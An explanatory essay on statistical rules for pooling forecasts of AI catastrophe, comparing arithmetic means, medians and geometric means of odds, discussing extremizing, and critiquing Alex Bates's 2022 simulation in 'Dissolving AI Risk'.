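After eight weeks of argument, the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. A government that has to act on such forecasts may want a single number. Statisticians call combining forecasts "pooling", and the result depends heavily on the rule used.

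### Three pooling rules

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters. The median is the middle forecast. To get the geometric mean of odds, we multiply everyone's odds together, take the nth root for n forecasters, and convert the result back to a probability. In log-odds, this is an ordinary average:

- pooled log-odds = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n

Suppose three people give catastrophe 0.1%, 10% and 90%. Their log-odds are −9.96, −3.17 and +3.17 bits, which average −3.3 bits, or 9%. The median is 10% and the arithmetic mean is 33%. The table shows what happens if the most optimistic of the three chooses a lower number and the others stay at 10% and 90%:

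| Lowest forecast | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.4% | 10% | 9.1% |
| One in a million | 33.3% | 10% | 1.0% |
| One in a billion | 33.3% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Zero | 33.3% | 10% | 0% |

If one person answers 0% or 100%, the geometric mean of odds gives that same answer for the whole group, and if the group contains both answers, the pooled forecast is undefined. This is a problem for data like the 2022 tournament's, which include some zeros. Replacing each zero with a tiny probability avoids it, but the result then depends on the probability chosen. In a group of 88, replacing one zero with one in a quadrillion rather than one in a billion lowers the average log-odds by 0.2 bits.

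The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. It depends mostly on the high forecasts and hardly changes if an optimist says one in a billion instead of 0.1%. For the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, the arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. These results are 2.7 bits apart in log-odds, almost as far apart as 20% and 70%.

A geometric mean of forecasts should use odds rather than probabilities. If two forecasters put the risk at 1% and 99%, the geometric mean of their probabilities is 9.9%. Their probabilities of survival are 99% and 1%, so the geometric mean is again 9.9%, but the combined probabilities of catastrophe and survival should add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 50% in both cases.

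### Pooling before or after new evidence

The main theoretical argument for averaging log-odds is that it fits well with Bayes' rule. Suppose two forecasters at 1% and 50% both learn something that they agree is eight times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. This adds three bits to each forecaster's log-odds, and so to the average. The pooled forecast is 45% whether we pool before or after updating. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and among rules that treat all forecasters equally, only averaging log-odds has it.

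With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether forecasters average their probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. The mean of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, which three bits of evidence would raise to 73%. If the forecasters update on the same evidence first, they reach 7.5% and 89%, and the mean is 48%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) argues that external Bayesianity is a fault, because new evidence should also change how much we trust each forecaster. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The forecaster at 50% should have given it a 45% chance of appearing, and the forecaster at 1% only an 11% chance. Once it appears, the first forecaster should get about four times as much weight as the second. With these weights, the mean of the updated forecasts is 73%, the same as when we pooled the forecasts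 before updating.

The arithmetic mean is therefore also consistent with Bayes' rule, if the weights change with the evidence. Averaging this way suits someone who thinks one of the two forecasters has the right model but doesn't know which.

### Results on resolved questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts from over 1,300 people to test pooling rules. On 69 questions about geopolitics, averaging log-odds got better Brier scores than the arithmetic mean or the median. Partly because of this result, the researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended in 2021 that people average log-odds by default. A reader then tried the rules on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

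| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Averaging log-odds did best of the three, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule.

The critic suspected that averaging log-odds had scored better only because it usually gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities. If the forecasters in these tests were underconfident, any rule that moved the pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100% would have improved it. Sevilla checked this on 899 Metaculus questions by making the results of both rules more extreme, each by roughly the amount that gave it the best score. The gap between their logarithmic scores shrank from 0.022 to 0.005, so the critic seems to have been mostly right.

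### Extremizing

Making a pooled forecast more extreme on purpose is called extremizing. The usual method is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor d greater than 1:

- extremized log-odds = d × average log-odds

With a factor of 1.5, the pooled forecast of 9% from the three people above becomes 3%.

Extremizing makes sense when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence worth two bits against catastrophe. Both are then at 20%, and so is any average of their forecasts. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would be at −4 bits, or about 6%, so the right extremizing factor, which multiplies the average log-odds, is 2. If they had both found the same evidence, the right factor would be 1.

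*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) explains extremizing along these lines, using the example of forecasters who have read different articles about an election. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) also considers forecasters who move their numbers towards 50% because they know they are missing information. Averaging their forecasts doesn't undo this caution, even if the group as a whole has the missing information.

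The philosopher Toby Ord gave an example in which even extremizing fails. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately reports a 50% chance that the third player will win. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so neither of them has it, and the third player is certain to win. Any average of 50% and 50% is 50%, and extremizing doesn't change it. To combine forecasts correctly, we need to know how the forecasters' evidence fits together, and we can't learn that from their numbers alone.

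People choose the factor by looking at past questions. In the data that Satopää and colleagues used, the best value was between 1.2 and 3.9. On Metaculus, a factor of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse and a factor of 1.5 made it better. The reader who had run the first Metaculus test warned against relying on such results. Unless a group is perfectly calibrated, some factor would have improved its past forecasts, but that factor may not improve the next ones. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and only slightly so afterwards.

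### With no record and shared sources

Nobody can choose a factor in this way for AI catastrophe, because no forecast of it has resolved. The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden offer a theoretical alternative. They looked for the factor that would do best in the worst case, assuming that each additional forecaster adds less information than the one before. For a large group it is about 1.7. Their method, which Sevilla adapted to log-odds, extremizes away from a baseline b, which need not be 50%:

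- extremized log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

The baseline is roughly the probability people would give before they had any particular evidence. On Metaculus, where 36% of the questions had resolved "yes", using 36% as the baseline gave better scores than using 50%.

The choice of baseline can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the pooled forecast of AI catastrophe. With a baseline of 50%, an extremizing factor of 1.7 lowers the pooled forecast of 9% to about 2%. With a baseline of 1%, the same factor raises it to about 35%, because 9% is above that baseline and so seems like evidence of danger. Reasonable people start from baselines even further apart than these, so the theory doesn't determine which way to extremize.

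Forecasters of AI catastrophe also probably don't have much separate evidence. Many of them, like the superforecasters in the tournament, have read the same material. Their disagreement probably comes mostly from different priors and different judgements of the same evidence. If so, extremizing would be a mistake, because it would count the same arguments many times.

External Bayesianity is also less useful here, because it applies only when people agree on the Bayes factors, and the sceptics and the concerned participants often didn't. For example, they disagreed about how much it would mean if alignment researchers changed their minds.

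The results on resolved questions provide little guidance. When everyone's forecast is between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than three percentage points. They differ most when some forecasts are tiny, and testing tiny probabilities takes a very large number of questions. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) divides the effects of pooling into changes in bias, information and noise. Averaging can cancel random noise but not a bias that everyone shares, and without outcomes nobody can tell how much of either there is.

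Sevilla added exceptions to his advice within weeks. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), he still preferred averaging log-odds, but recommended the median for data with badly calibrated outliers that can't be removed. The tournament's answers fit that description fairly well. For estimates that come from mutually exclusive assumptions, he recommended the arithmetic mean.

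### Averaging over one's own uncertainty

Another example from Ord shows why that exception matters. Two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One says there is a 50% chance that it will collapse tonight, and the other says one in ten trillion. Averaging their log-odds gives about one in three million, which seems low enough for a guest to stay. But a guest who has no idea which surveyor is right should put the chance at about 25% and stay elsewhere.

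The guest is averaging over her own uncertainty, which is different from finding a compromise between two people. One person can be uncertain in this way about AI without consulting anyone. Suppose she thinks the risk could be anywhere from one in a million to one, with her uncertainty spread evenly over the orders of magnitude. She finds it as likely to be between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between 10% and 100%. "The risk" here has to mean something other than her current credence, such as the credence she would have if she knew how hard alignment was. The two usual summaries of her beliefs are:

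- median = 0.1%
- mean = (1 − 10⁻⁶) / ln(10⁶) = 7.2%

The mean is so much higher because she gives a one-in-six chance that the risk is above 10%, and those cases contribute about nine tenths of the mean. Two people with exactly these beliefs could report 0.1% and 7%, and appear to disagree by more than six bits.

Only the 7% figure is her credence in catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave an example in which you toss a fair coin to decide which of two biased coins to toss next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The chance that the second toss lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean. In another of the commenter's examples, there is a 99% chance that catastrophe is certain and a 1% chance that it is impossible. The geometric mean of 100% and 0% is zero, although the overall chance of catastrophe is 99%. Someone who reports the median or a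 geometric mean may be accurately describing a typical possibility, but she isn't stating her own probability of catastrophe.

### Bates's simulation

This was the main dispute about *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Alex Bates wrote in 2022 for a Future Fund contest. The contest offered prizes for arguments that would change the fund's estimates of the danger from AI. Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the effective altruism forum, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed someone had built AGI. When Bates asked directly for the chance that an out-of-control AGI would then cause a catastrophe, the average answer was 23%.

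Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each was the product of six answers, one for each step, with a respondent chosen at random for each answer. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilizations. Just over half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds gave Bates's headline figure of 1.6%.

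Low forecasts are common because one low answer can make the whole product small, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. If one falls to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product is only 1.3%. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, and that people in the field were overestimating it because they ignored this effect.

Several readers objected that if the artificial forecasts represent worlds we might be in, the overall probability has to be their arithmetic mean, which was 9.65%. One showed that 1.6% is impossible on this reading, because Bates had found a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

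Bates replied that either average was defensible and that the distribution mattered more, because a dangerous world and a safe one call for different strategies. For example, a house might have a 50% chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. Bates also accepted that the 1.6% implied that most respondents' answers were wrong, since they had given single probabilities despite being uncertain.

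The advice about the house is good, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure. Until you find out who did the wiring, a fair insurance premium depends on the arithmetic mean of the two risks. Someone who is uncertain can also reasonably give a single probability, because it already averages over everything she is uncertain about.

There is also little reason to think that the artificial forecasts correspond to possible worlds. One reader compared someone who thinks survival depends on a coin toss with someone who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with 99% survival, or very hard, with 1%. Both would answer 50% in the survey, so Bates's method can't distinguish them. The proportion of artificial forecasts below 3% reflects how much the respondents disagreed and how many steps Bates multiplied, not how likely each respondent thought a low-risk world was.

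Drawing the steps from different people causes a further problem. Suppose one respondent gives 10% at all six steps and another gives 99%. Their own products are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the low answers. Bates acknowledged that the method breaks down when answers are correlated, but found the correlations in the survey fairly weak. A reader's question led to a direct comparison:

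| How the six answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn from different respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The drop from 17.3% to 1.6% is 3.7 bits in log-odds. Mixing the respondents accounts for 0.5 to 1 bit of this, depending on whether it comes before or after the change in the type of average, which accounts for the rest.

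The headline figure also depended on a few very low answers. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Bates had already changed every answer of 0% to 1%, so an answer of 0.1% counted as more optimistic than an answer of 0%. Another commenter thought the choice of respondents mattered more than the method of averaging, and pointed to a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk in which the lowest answer was 1.9%.

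The survey is more useful for showing where people disagree. Respondents had to assume that AGI exists, so their views about when it will arrive could affect the answers only indirectly. The 14 who considered themselves at least partly expert gave nearly the same average probability that alignment is hard as the whole group did (76% against 73%). The two groups differed most on whether a misbehaving AI that had gained some power would go on to disempower humanity. Those 14 put this at 76% on average, against 57% for the whole group. On a log scale, that step accounts for about three fifths of the difference between the two groups' overall products.
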